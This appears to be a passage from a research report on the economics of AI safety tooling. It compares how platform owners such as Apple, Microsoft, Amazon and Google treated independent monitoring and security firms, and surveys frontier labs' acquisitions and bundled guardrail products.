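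Kamepalli and colleagues found that in the three years after major purchases by Google and Facebook, venture investment in start-ups in the same field fell by more than 40%, and the number of deals fell by more than 20%. After purchases by other companies in the software industry, investment rose by more than 40%. The sample was only nine apps, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the three researchers work. They call the evidence suggestive but too limited to settle antitrust policy.

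One rival explanation is that investors had backed several similar start-ups in the hope that Google would buy one of them. Once Google chose one, the others would lose their most likely buyer and their funding, even if no early customers had waited. Kamepalli and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at start-ups in a similar field that were not close substitutes for the one purchased, and the fall in funding was, if anything, larger.

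Koski, Kässi and Braesemann tested the idea on much more data in *Killers on the road of emerging start-ups*. They followed more than 700 product markets in the United States and the European Union from the early 2000s to 2021, and compared markets where the largest American technology companies had bought a firm with markets where they had not. After a purchase, fewer companies entered the market and venture funding fell, in both regions. The larger sample makes coincidence a less likely explanation. But Koski and colleagues concede that their results also fit another explanation, that the best target has already been bought and investors consider the market full. They add that innovation inside the buying company could make up for the market's loss.

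Koski and colleagues' literature review shows that researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect of acquisitions by large technology companies. Gugler and colleagues (2025) find less entry and less venture funding after purchases by the five largest technology companies. Prado and Bauer (2022) find that venture investment rises after such purchases, though the increase fades within a few quarters. Affeldt and Kesler (2021) report that app developers update their apps less once a dominant company has bought one of their competitors. Eisfeld (2024) finds that the chance of being bought draws more companies into software markets but makes the newcomers less varied.

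Eisfeld's result may be the most relevant to safety tools. If founders expect to sell to a frontier lab, there could be plenty of start-ups, but most would make what a lab wants to own. Kamepalli and colleagues' model fits less well because it relies on people wanting the platform that many others use, while a bank's guardrail works about as well even if few other banks have it. But the reason to wait still applies, because a bank that expects its lab to buy a testing tool and bundle it with the lab's AI has little reason to spend months integrating the independent version.

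### Apple's Screen Time and the parental-control apps

Apple had a direct interest in independent apps that limited children's iPhone time, because they restricted use of its own product. In September 2018 it released Screen Time, a free feature of the iPhone's operating system that reports how long people spend in each app and lets parents set limits. Over the following months, Apple rejected updates to similar apps, required their developers to remove features, or removed the apps from its store. In April 2019 the New York Times reported, from an analysis with the data firm Sensor Tower, that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps.

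The dispute concerned mobile device management (MDM), which Apple designed for employers to control the phones they issue to staff. Whoever manages a phone this way can block apps, change settings and see some of what is on the device. Developers of parental-control apps had adopted MDM because an ordinary iPhone app cannot block another app, and Apple offered no other way to do so.

Apple replied publicly the day after the article appeared, saying that MDM could give an outside company access to a child's location, app use, email accounts and browsing history, and that hackers could exploit it too. Apple said it removed the apps for security reasons and that competition played no part. It had begun to examine the practice in early 2017 and changed its guidelines that summer, a year before it announced Screen Time. It also said it gave developers 30 days to submit a version that complied.

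The developers answered that Apple had known how their apps worked and had approved them for years. They objected to the short notice and vague explanations, and pointed out that enforcement became strict only around the time Apple had its own product. Some of their apps did things that Screen Time did not, such as letting a parent with an Android phone manage a child's iPhone. Two of the companies, Kidslox and Qustodio, complained to the European Commission. The security company Kaspersky, whose Safe Kids app Apple had restricted, complained to the Russian competition authority, which ruled in 2020 that Apple had abused its dominant position.

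In June 2019 Apple changed its rules to let parental-control apps use mobile device management (MDM) in limited cases, if they did not sell the data, use it for other purposes or disclose it to anyone else. Two years later Apple gave developers an official way to build on Screen Time's controls.

Apple's privacy concern was reasonable, since a careless or dishonest company with this much access to children's phones could do real harm. But the 2019 rule suggests that Apple could have addressed most of that concern without removing the apps. The House subcommittee's staff drew that conclusion in their 2020 report on digital markets, and noted that Apple had acted only after a public outcry. They also cited an internal request for Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to approve a message presenting the removals as being about children's privacy, not competition. That request is weak evidence of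 motive, because Apple would have prepared the same message if it sincerely believed it.

Apple's motive made little practical difference to the developers. They lost sales for months while the rule was in force, and the later change did not recover those sales. An outside monitoring tool could face the same problem. It may need deep access to an agent's records, and a lab could restrict that access for partly or wholly genuine security reasons at the same time as it introduces its own monitor.

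### What carries over to safety tools

Amazon's pattern of entry probably applies in part to AI labs. A guardrail that sells widely shows a lab that customers want one, while a service that requires long work with each customer is less attractive to copy. A lab's entry could also help outside suppliers by drawing attention to guardrails, as Google Photos did for other photo apps. When a lab advertises its own guardrail, some customers will realise they need one and compare what is available. But people can keep several photo apps on a phone for free, whereas each additional guardrail requires another contract and may delay every reply. A business that finds the lab's version adequate may therefore not consider others.

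Working with several labs may not keep a supplier's tool on the market. In Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi's study, developers with a second platform used it as a way out, leaving file management for other products. A company that sells guardrails for several labs' models might also move to other products if one large lab began giving its own guardrails away. The company would survive, but customers of all the labs would lose the tool.

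Suppliers that sell guardrails directly to customers are safer than the parental-control developers were, because iPhone owners could normally install apps only from Apple's store. Evaluators of unreleased models lack this protection because they depend on a lab for access.

The statistical studies measure updates, prices, downloads, product ranges and funding. None of them measures whether a product reports honestly on the platform owner, because photo apps and toy sellers don't report on it at all. Parental-control apps are the closest comparison. Fred Stutzman, whose app Freedom was among those Apple had removed, asked in the New York Times whether anyone could trust Apple to want people to spend less time on their phones. Answering him would require comparing how much Screen Time and the independent apps each reduced children's phone use, which counts of updates and downloads don't measure.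 The same measures would miss a similar problem with safety tools. After a lab bought a testing company, the company might release more updates, charge less and win more customers while quietly dropping the tests on which the lab's own models did badly.

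## What happened to outside security and monitoring firms on Windows and in the cloud?

Security and monitoring products resemble AI safety tools more closely than photo apps do, because they monitor other software and the platform owner decides how much they can monitor. Outside companies have sold antivirus software for Windows since the early 1990s, and since 2006 they have competed with Microsoft's own. In the cloud, where businesses rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, other outside firms monitor whole networks of these machines.

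### What a security product can see from the kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory, controls the hardware and prevents programs from interfering with one another. Code that runs in the kernel has complete control of the computer. Ordinary programs run outside it, in user mode, and must go through the kernel to open a file or start another program.

Ransomware is a program that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. If an employee opens an email attachment containing ransomware, a security product with a component in the kernel is notified as the program starts and can stop it before it does anything. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on Windows design, told Geller (2026), a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, that a product in user mode is notified only afterwards, which may be too late if the program works quickly. Jeff Tang, a security consultant,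 pointed out that such a product has no more power than the malware, so the malware has an equal chance of shutting it down.

The drawback of working in the kernel is that a fault there can crash the whole computer, while a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

### The Vista dispute of 2006

For years, security companies monitored Windows by altering its kernel while it ran. When a program asked to open a file, the kernel looked up the address of the right routine in a table. Security companies replaced that address with the address of their own code, which scanned the file first. Criminals used the same method to hide malware, so Microsoft added PatchGuard to the 64-bit versions of Windows, including the then-forthcoming Vista. PatchGuard checks the table and similar structures and halts the computer if anything has changed them. Channel Insider's *Security, Hypocrisy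 and the Kernel Patching Spat* defends this decision and adds that Microsoft left the 32-bit versions alone largely out of consideration for companies such as McAfee that relied on the old method.

The security companies objected to PatchGuard and to the Windows Security Center, which warns users who have no working firewall or antivirus program. According to Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006), Symantec, the maker of Norton, was the loudest opponent. It wanted the same access to Windows that Microsoft's own security products had, and it took its case to the European Commission. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported that McAfee bought a full-page ad in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting security companies out of vital parts of the system. Microsoft had begun selling its own antivirus subscription, Windows Live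 OneCare, a few months earlier, so the timing was suspicious even though the security reason was sound, as was also the case when Apple later restricted parental-control apps.

In October 2006 Microsoft made two concessions to security companies, according to a news report from that month quoted in the technology newsletter Stratechery. It would give them a way to reach the kernel of 64-bit Vista for monitoring, and would let them switch off parts of the Security Center when a customer installed their own version. About a week later McAfee complained that Microsoft had not kept its promise on kernel access, according to CDRinfo, a technology news site. Microsoft delivered the finished interfaces only in early 2008, with the first large update to Vista. It kept PatchGuard, so outside companies could no longer alter the kernel, but they could still run their own components in it and receive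 notice of important events.

### Equal access and a free competitor

OneCare sold poorly, and in September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with Microsoft Security Essentials, a free download. Less than three months later, Microsoft (2009) gave the European Commission a public undertaking on how its main products would work with those of other companies. Most of it concerns servers, documents and web standards, but in one clause Microsoft promised to document every Windows interface that its own security products use and to make those interfaces available to competitors. If publishing an interface would create a security risk, Microsoft could instead license it to security companies, royalty-free and on fair terms. Microsoft's general counsel, Brad Smith, had listed the clause in an October statement (Microsoft, 2009) among changes that answered security companies' objections to an earlier draft.

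The clause guarantees equal access and does not mention the kernel, so Microsoft could comply by narrowing other firms' access as long as it narrowed its own to match. Microsoft could also end the undertaking on a year's notice from December 2019. The undertaking did not stop Microsoft from giving away a competing product. In October 2012 Microsoft built a full antivirus program, Windows Defender, into Windows 8, where it ran unless the user or the computer's maker had installed another one.

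Kaspersky, the Russian security company, complained about Microsoft's use of this position to the Russian competition authority in 2016, and to the European Commission and Germany's cartel office in June 2017. It said Microsoft had cut the time outside companies had to make their products compatible with a new version of Windows from about two months to about a week. If a product was not ready, the upgrade switched it off and turned on Defender. Kaspersky also objected to limits on the messages it could show customers whose subscriptions were running out.

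Microsoft acknowledged that an upgrade could temporarily disable parts of an incompatible antivirus product, but said that about 95% of Windows 10 computers already had a compatible one. In August 2017 it agreed to give outside companies more time with each new version before release. It also let them use their own renewal messages, and replaced an easily dismissed warning about expired antivirus software with one that stayed on screen until users chose a product. Kaspersky dropped its complaints. None of these changes concerned the kernel, so a company can have full technical access and still lose customers through defaults, warnings and the timing of updates.

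Many users had good reason to welcome the built-in product because they had no other. Microsoft estimated in 2013 that about 24% of the world's Windows computers lacked up-to-date antivirus software and were five and a half times as likely to be infected as the rest. Some of that difference probably reflects other habits, since people who neglect antivirus software may also neglect updates. But a program that runs by default protects people who wouldn't install one themselves. By April 2026 Microsoft was telling most Windows 11 users that they did not need another antivirus product, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft quietly reveals whether you need a third-party antivirus software* (2026).

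Microsoft's antivirus software was poor at first. In late 2012 the German testing institute AV-TEST refused to certify Security Essentials because it missed too many new threats. By 2019 AV-TEST was giving Defender full marks. Anyone can get a copy of Windows and test it, so Microsoft could not prevent the bad result by withholding access, and customers could follow the improvement through independent tests.

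### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American company, sells businesses a product called Falcon that records activity on their computers and blocks attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, and Microsoft tests and signs that part before it can run. CrowdStrike also sends out small data files several times a day to help Falcon recognise new attacks, but Microsoft did not check these files. On 19 July 2024, one of them caused Falcon to read a twenty-first item from a list that held only twenty. Because the error happened in the kernel, it crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them one by one.

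About 8.5 million computers failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines by Microsoft's estimate. But a disproportionate share belonged to large organisations, including airlines, banks and hospitals. Geller reports that Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

Microsoft blamed the 2009 undertaking for the outage. *Microsoft blames EU for global IT outage* (Brussels Signal, 2024) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal the company could not legally close off Windows as Apple closes its own system, because it had promised security companies the same access it had itself. A Commission spokesperson replied that Microsoft was free to choose its business model and to adapt its security to new threats within competition law. The spokesperson told Armangau that Microsoft had never raised a security concern with the Commission, before or after the outage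 (*European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*, 2024).

The Internet Governance Project's *Mandated Interoperability & Cybersecurity* (2024) takes a position between the two. It argues that opening the kernel allowed a thriving market in security products to develop but also increased the risk of an accident, and that regulators have to accept some of that risk to get the market. However, it dates Microsoft's concession over Vista to 2009, confusing the 2006 change to Vista with the undertaking Microsoft gave three years later.

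The wording of the undertaking favours the Commission. It prevented Microsoft from shutting rivals out of the kernel while its own products stayed there, but Microsoft could still have built a safer interface outside the kernel and moved everyone to it, including Defender. Apple began doing this on Macs in 2019. Microsoft's best argument is that the work would have been slow and expensive because it had many more outside products to accommodate than Apple, and what has happened since the outage supports that.

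### Moving security products out of the kernel

Four months after the outage, Microsoft announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, which includes a way for security products to run in user mode. Microsoft promised selected security companies a private trial version for July 2025 (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). Geller reported in March 2026 that about a dozen of the roughly 100 companies in Microsoft's programme for antivirus makers were working closely with it on the project. Their employees had to sign non-disclosure agreements, and each company had to list every feature of its product so that Microsoft could try to preserve it.

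Microsoft released the result, the Windows endpoint security platform, for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that Windows itself now monitors activity involving files, running programs and system settings, and notifies the security product, which can block that activity. This answers part of Yosifovich's objection that user-mode products detect attacks too late. Windows also has ways to recover if a security product causes problems during start-up.

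Adoption is only starting. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to support the platform in at least one product by the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of 2027. Microsoft expects to have a preview version of Defender that uses it in the first quarter of 2027. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu describes the platform as a way to "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, which suggests that Falcon will stay there for now. The platform is optional for now, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, so vendors can keep software in the kernel. Tony Anscombe of ESET expects some software to move out and some to remain.

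A company that moves its code out of the kernel will depend on Microsoft's interface for the kinds of event it sees, whereas before it wrote its own kernel code and decided what that code looked for. Outside companies did influence the interface's design. CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors* reports that David Weston, the Microsoft executive in charge of the work, said dozens of them had sent specifications, some hundreds of pages long. Small companies outside the inner group probably had less influence, and a product with a new method of detection may need a kind of event that nobody asked for.

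How much this matters depends on whether Defender keeps access to the kernel that its rivals lose. If it does, Microsoft will have the advantage that Symantec feared in 2006. If Defender works only through the new platform, any gap in the platform will hurt Microsoft as much as its rivals. Rivals have some protection in Europe under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. Microsoft's *How to submit a DMA request for Windows Data or Interoperability* acknowledges that the Act entitles outside companies to the same Windows features that Microsoft's own applications can use. Companies elsewhere have to rely more on Microsoft's interest in keeping them. Weston told CRN that Microsoft competes with these vendors but benefits overall from their success. However, John Snyder, a Microsoft reseller, concluded in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes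 Ability To Run Services* that customers may have less need for other companies' tools if the built-in ones are strong enough.

Microsoft is also extending its built-in controls to AI. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reports that Microsoft presented the new platform alongside Execution Containers, which it is promoting as a framework for governing AI agents on business computers. Outside companies that want to sell controls for agents on Windows will compete with Microsoft's own almost from the start, whereas antivirus companies had the market to themselves for more than a decade.

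### Home users and businesses

The companies that sold antivirus software to home users mostly survived, but there are fewer of them and they now sell a wider range of products. Symantec's consumer revenue fell from about $2.1 billion in the year to March 2012 to about $1.7 billion four years later. Defender can't account for all of that decline, because phones and free rivals such as Avast also drew attention away from paid antivirus software for PCs. Avast bought AVG in 2016. Symantec sold its business division in 2019, renamed itself NortonLifeLock, and bought Avira and then Avast. The combined company, Gen Digital, had revenue of about $3.9 billion in the year to March 2025. That includes identity theft protection, VPNs and other services, so it doesn't show how many people still pay specifically for antivirus protection.

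McAfee also split, selling its business division in 2021 for $4 billion. The following year, a group of investors bought the remaining consumer company for more than $14 billion, including its debt. At that price, they presumably expected it to survive competition from Microsoft's Defender.

Security companies that sell to businesses grew much faster. CrowdStrike's revenue rose from $250 million in the year to January 2019 to $3.95 billion in the year to January 2025, even though Microsoft included a similar product in its most expensive business subscription. The outage happened in that last year, and CrowdStrike still reported keeping 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers afterward. The Internet Governance Project put the market for this kind of software at nearly $15 billion in 2024 and CrowdStrike's share at about 20%. Microsoft, which was also growing, had the largest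 share, at roughly a quarter by the research firm IDC's estimate for 2023.

Businesses had reasons to pay that home users lacked. A large company runs Macs and Linux servers as well as Windows, and wants one security product for all of them. It also wants to investigate and watch for attacks, not just delete viruses. CrowdStrike's Falcon records what happened on each machine so that investigators can trace how an intruder got in, a record home users seldom need. CrowdStrike also sells the services of analysts who watch for attacks around the clock.

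Some businesses may also have preferred not to buy security from the company whose software they were protecting. CrowdStrike has encouraged that preference by criticising Microsoft's security failures in its marketing. But its sales figures don't separate customers who distrusted Microsoft from those who just thought Falcon was better.

### Datadog and the clouds' own monitoring

Datadog sells software that tracks whether a company's servers and applications are working properly. It competes with free or cheap monitoring tools built into three cloud platforms. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud, launched its own monitoring service, CloudWatch, in 2009, a year before Datadog began. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud have equivalents. Datadog's revenue still rose from $363 million in 2019 to $2.68 billion in 2024.

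Datadog collects data through a small program that customers install on the machines they rent and, with their permission, from the measurements that each cloud publishes about its own services. A retailer that runs its website on AWS, its accounts on Azure and some older systems in its own building can then follow a failed payment through all three on one screen. Each cloud's own monitoring tools usually work best inside that cloud. The clouds also earn money from Datadog. It rents computing from them, and customers who can see that their systems work are more willing to move others to the cloud. A cloud that drove Datadog away might gain some monitoring revenue but lose more in what Datadog pays it for computing.

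The customer can install Datadog's program on a rented server without the cloud provider's permission. This is harder with services the provider runs itself, such as a managed database, because the customer doesn't control the underlying machine. For those services, Datadog depends much more on the data the provider chooses to publish.

A platform owner that controls access to records can limit what outside monitoring firms detect, as a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft showed. Hackers linked to China read American officials' email hosted by Microsoft. State Department security staff noticed because they were checking a log of which messages someone had opened, which Microsoft supplied only with its most expensive licences. Organisations on cheaper licences didn't have this log, so no monitoring firm they hired could check it. After criticism, Microsoft agreed to give more customers the logs at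 no extra cost. A business whose AI agent runs on a lab's platform could similarly depend on the lab for the records its monitoring firm needs.

### Elastic and Amazon's copy

Elastic had a different problem, because Amazon could sell Elastic's own product. Shay Banon released Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data, in 2010. Companies often use it to search their system logs. The Elasticsearch licence let anyone use, change and sell the code, and in 2015 Amazon began offering it as a paid service on AWS. Amazon did not have to match Elastic's research, and AWS customers could add the service to their existing bill.

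Elastic sued Amazon in 2019 for using the Elasticsearch name. In January 2021 it changed the licence for new versions, giving users a choice of two sets of terms. One banned offering the software as a hosted service. The other allowed it, but only if the provider published the code of all the surrounding software that ran the service, which Amazon was very unlikely to accept. A week later Amazon announced a fork, meaning that it would take the last version under the old licence and develop it separately. It named the fork OpenSearch.

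The two products then grew apart, which caused some problems for their users. In August 2021 Elastic changed the programs that applications use to connect to Elasticsearch so that they no longer worked with Amazon's version, and Amazon published replacements. In this case the smaller company restricted the connection. Amazon agreed to stop using the Elasticsearch name when the lawsuit ended in 2022. By 2024 Banon considered the confusion between the products largely over and added an open-source licence again, though one that requires anyone who offers a modified version as a service to share the changes. A few weeks later Amazon handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

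Elastic survived, and its revenue rose from $608 million in the year to April 2021 to $1.48 billion in the year to April 2025. Nobody can tell how much larger it would be without OpenSearch. It gave up some of the openness that had attracted developers, and it permanently lost the customers who stayed with OpenSearch. Makers of safety tools who publish their code face the same choice about how open to stay, because a lab or a cloud provider can offer a hosted copy.

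### Wiz and Google's promise

Assaf Rappaport and three colleagues, who had earlier sold a security company to Microsoft, founded Wiz in 2020. Wiz looks for dangerous combinations of mistakes in a company's cloud systems, such as a server that is open to the internet, has a known flaw and also holds a password to the customer database. The customer gives Wiz permission to read the settings of its cloud accounts and scan copies of its disks, so it doesn't have to install a program on each machine. Wiz works on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle's cloud, each of which has its own security tools.

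Google chose to buy the cloud security firm Wiz. Wiz turned down $23 billion from Google's parent company in 2024, after the two sides could not agree on whether it would remain a separate unit, according to Techzine's *Google closes $32B Wiz deal, its largest acquisition ever*. Google offered $32 billion in March 2025. The US Department of Justice cleared the deal that autumn, and the European Commission cleared it in February 2026. Neither regulator imposed conditions, according to *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026) by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Google. Google (2026) announced that it had completed the purchase on 11 March.

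Google promised that Wiz would keep its brand and keep serving customers of the other clouds, which CRN's *Google Closes $32B Wiz Acquisition* lists as AWS, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators did not make this a condition, so the promise rests mainly on Google's commercial interest, which is currently strong. Google's cloud is smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's, so limiting Wiz to Google Cloud would eliminate most of its market and much of the value Google paid for.

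But Google bought a similar company, Stackdriver, in 2014. Stackdriver began as a service for monitoring systems on AWS. For some years Google offered a version that covered both AWS and Google Cloud, but the product became Google Cloud's own monitoring service. Google could do this without breaking a promise or cutting anyone off, because it could decide each year which cloud its engineers should work on first.

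The purchase also affects Wiz's independence. Wiz's researchers made their name partly by finding flaws in cloud platforms. In 2021 they discovered that they could get the keys to thousands of customers' databases on Azure, and they published the details after Microsoft had fixed the problem. Now they will be reporting on their employer when they find a flaw in Google Cloud, and Microsoft's customers may question their motive when they find one in Azure. Google might not interfere with their work at all, but, as with Meta's stake in Scale AI, outsiders would have trouble confirming that.

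### Four features compared

These outcomes might have depended on whether customers used several platforms, how deep into the platform the product had to reach, how much better it was than the built-in version, and whether any law or legal agreement protected it.

| Firms | Customers use several platforms | Access needed | Lead over the built-in product | Legal protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
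| Home antivirus sellers | Seldom, on PCs | Kernel | Large at first, small by 2019 | 2009 undertaking, later the Digital Markets Act | Merged and added other services |
| CrowdStrike | Usually | Kernel | Large enough for many businesses to pay | Same as above | Grew quickly |
| Datadog | Often | Customer's machines and the clouds' published data | Large across clouds, smaller within one | No special rule | Grew quickly |
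| Elastic | Often | Ordinary hosting | None over Amazon's copy until the products diverged | Its licence and trademark | Grew beside a fork |
| Wiz | Usually | Read permission from the customer | Large across clouds | No special rule | Grew, then sold to Google |

The two Windows rows make the most useful comparison because CrowdStrike and the sellers of home antivirus software worked on the same operating system, used the same kernel and had the same legal protection. They fared differently because CrowdStrike's customers had many kinds of machine and a use for a much better product, while home users had a single PC and were content with what came with it. Guaranteed access let both kinds of company compete, but it didn't give home users a reason to pay.

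Legal protection seems to matter more when a product needs deeper access than its customers can grant. Datadog and Wiz managed without a special rule because their customers could grant most of the access. Symantec's customers could not grant access to the Vista kernel, and without pressure from the Commission, Microsoft might have conceded less or taken longer. A guardrail that a business places between its own application and a lab's model is in roughly the same position as Datadog. An evaluator of unreleased models is closer to Symantec's position in 2006, and has no equivalent of the 2009 undertaking unless lawmakers or the labs create one.

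In four of the five rows, including those for all the fast-growing companies, customers used several platforms. Serving these customers gave the companies an advantage that a single platform's own tool could not easily match. That advantage helped Wiz survive commercially, but it also made the company worth $32 billion to one of the platforms, which led to the loss of its independence.

These comparisons have a serious weakness because they include only companies that became well known. A monitoring company that failed in its second year, after a cloud provider added its main feature, would leave few records and no revenue figures. Five cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features that tend to occur together. Lacework shows how looking only at survivors can mislead. It sold security across several clouds and had much the same access as Wiz, and investors valued it at $8.3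 billion in 2021. In 2024 the security company Fortinet bought it for reportedly less than $200 million. Lacework seems to have lost mainly to Wiz and other outside rivals, not to the cloud providers.

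## What safety tools have frontier labs bought, built or bundled so far?

Frontier labs have bought a handful of companies that test or protect AI systems, or hired away their teams, mostly for their evaluation tools and staff. Established security companies have bought many more, including most of the guardrail start-ups that have been sold. The labs have generally built their own guardrails, and both the labs and the large cloud providers offer guardrails with their models for free or at low cost.

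### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Promptfoo began in 2024 as free software for testing prompts, and its developer later sold a fuller version to large businesses. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it, with 130,000 active each month. According to OpenAI, teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used it. The company had grown to only 23 people, and SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives its reported value in July 2025 as $86 million.

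OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026 without giving a price. The deal still had to meet the usual closing conditions, but a week later Promptfoo's project page carried a note that the company had joined OpenAI. OpenAI promised to keep building the open-source project alongside the version for Frontier. Webster and D'Angelo also promised that Promptfoo would continue to support "a diverse range of providers and models". Neither announcement specifies how long these promises will last. Like Google's promise that Wiz would keep serving other clouds, they depend mainly on the buyer's commercial interest.

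Eight months later, OpenAI was keeping both promises. The software still had the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Cankurt's review *Promptfoo*, updated in November 2026, lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's Azure among the suppliers whose models the software can test, along with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Recent versions have added support for more suppliers. A profile by Sacra, which researches private companies, also names Mistral, Cohere and Amazon's Bedrock. So the bank in the earlier example can still run the same tests on three labs' models and compare the results.

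In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would shut down its own testing product, Evals, on 30 November, and recommended that customers move to Promptfoo. Evals ran tests and kept the results on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo keeps tests in a file that a team can store with its own code and run on its own machines. Both can test other companies' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains for Evals. Customers who move have to recreate their tests by hand, and OpenAI warns that some scores may not match the old ones.

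OpenAI replaced a tool tied to its platform with Promptfoo, which makes it easier for users to compare models and leave OpenAI. That is a better result for users than you would expect from the theory of bundling. But before the purchase, customers who didn't want to rely on OpenAI's own tests could use Promptfoo instead, and now OpenAI owns that too.

The licence gives users some protection if OpenAI changes its mind, because another company could fork the last open version, as Amazon did with Elasticsearch. But the fork would lack the service on Promptfoo's own servers that, before the sale, generated many of its attacks by default. Attacks also go out of date quickly, so people would have to keep writing new ones. OpenAI could weaken Promptfoo as a test of its own models by spending less on that work, without changing the licence or dropping support for rivals' models. Eight months is too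 short to rule this out, given that Google took years to turn Stackdriver into a service for its own cloud.

### Other companies the labs absorbed

Promptfoo's users have fared better than the customers of most other companies that labs absorbed. In April 2025 OpenAI hired the founders of Context.ai, which helped developers evaluate their AI products, and Context.ai began closing its service. Four months later Anthropic did much the same with Humanloop, which made software for businesses to manage and evaluate AI applications. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reported that the three founders and several engineers and researchers moved to Anthropic, which did not buy the company's assets or intellectual property.

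Humanloop (2025) told customers on 13 August that its platform would close on 8 September and that they would then permanently lose access to any data left on it. They had less than four weeks to move their tests and records. A regulator that looked only at asset transfers might have missed the deal, although it affected customers more drastically than the Promptfoo purchase did.

OpenAI also agreed to buy Neptune, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025). Neptune's software helps researchers monitor what happens inside a model during training. It is more a development tool than a safety tool, but its outside customers were similarly affected, because Neptune announced that it would close its service to them.

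Anthropic's clearest purchase of a security company is Opaque Systems. *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the purchase as complete on 19 October 2026. Opaque worked on confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data protected even while a program is using it. For instance, a hospital could let an agent work on patient records without exposing them to the company that runs the servers. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported in *IA et informatique confidentielle* that Anthropic would use Opaque's technology and teams to make agents more secure.

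SiliconANGLE (2026) had already listed Anthropic among Opaque's customers in May, alongside ServiceNow and Accenture, and reported that investors had valued Opaque at $300 million in February. Opaque is winding down as a company, according to the Japanese security news site セキュリティ対策Lab's *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (2026), so its other customers now have to find another supplier.

In August, two months before Opaque's sale to Anthropic, the Linux Foundation (2026) took over TRACE, a specification that Opaque had developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the research institute TII. TRACE sets out how hardware can be used to authenticate a record of what an agent did while it was running, so that an outsider can check it. Any monitoring company can still build on the specification, and Anthropic can't withdraw it. But the company that contributed it is no longer independent, and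 the specification is of little use to a monitoring company unless the labs and cloud providers adopt it.

### Deals that OpenAI has only discussed

OpenAI's largest reported move was to explore buying Goodfire, but no purchase has followed. Goodfire is a start-up that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an answer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to find out why its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. During that time its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says the talks were about either an acquisition or a partnership. Goodfire was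 still a separate company on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it as one of four outside assessors.

The reported price was at least four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in its previous funding round, which the company announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Some of that premium may have been for particular people, since Altman was especially interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Goodfire. A sale would also have given OpenAI control of a company partly funded by Anthropic, its closest rival.

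OpenAI has also held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*. The article presents the talks as part of OpenAI's plan to build a substantial cybersecurity business. Trail of Bits isn't mainly an AI safety company, though it has audited AI software. Early talks often fail, so neither this approach nor the one to Goodfire counts as a completed deal.

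### Safety products that come with the model

A business that rents a model gets some safety tools with it. How far these tools can replace an outside product depends on what they check and whether they work with other companies' models.

OpenAI's free moderation service scores text and images for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. It can score text from any source, but it doesn't check for jailbreaks or enforce a bank's rules on investment advice. OpenAI's guardrail library handles more of these tasks. The code is free, but several of its checks use an OpenAI model to judge the text, and the developer pays the normal price for each call. Developers can also connect the library to other models that accept requests in the same format. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort text according to a policy the developer writes. Anyone can download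 them and use them to check any model's output, paying only for the computing.

Anthropic builds more of its protection into the model service. Since May 2025 it has run classifiers, small models that screen text, alongside its most capable models to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Customers pay nothing extra for the classifiers and can't transfer them to a rival's model. The classifiers don't replace the bank's guardrail, because they enforce Anthropic's rules rather than the bank's.

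In September 2026 Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a monitoring product that competes more directly with outside firms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a conflict between privacy and safety. Many businesses want zero data retention, meaning the lab keeps no copy of their prompts and answers, but some misuse is hard to detect unless someone can watch the traffic for abnormal behaviour. The product checks traffic for misuse and stores the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. It will work with Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds and on Anthropic's own platform, but Anthropic has announced no version for other labs' models.

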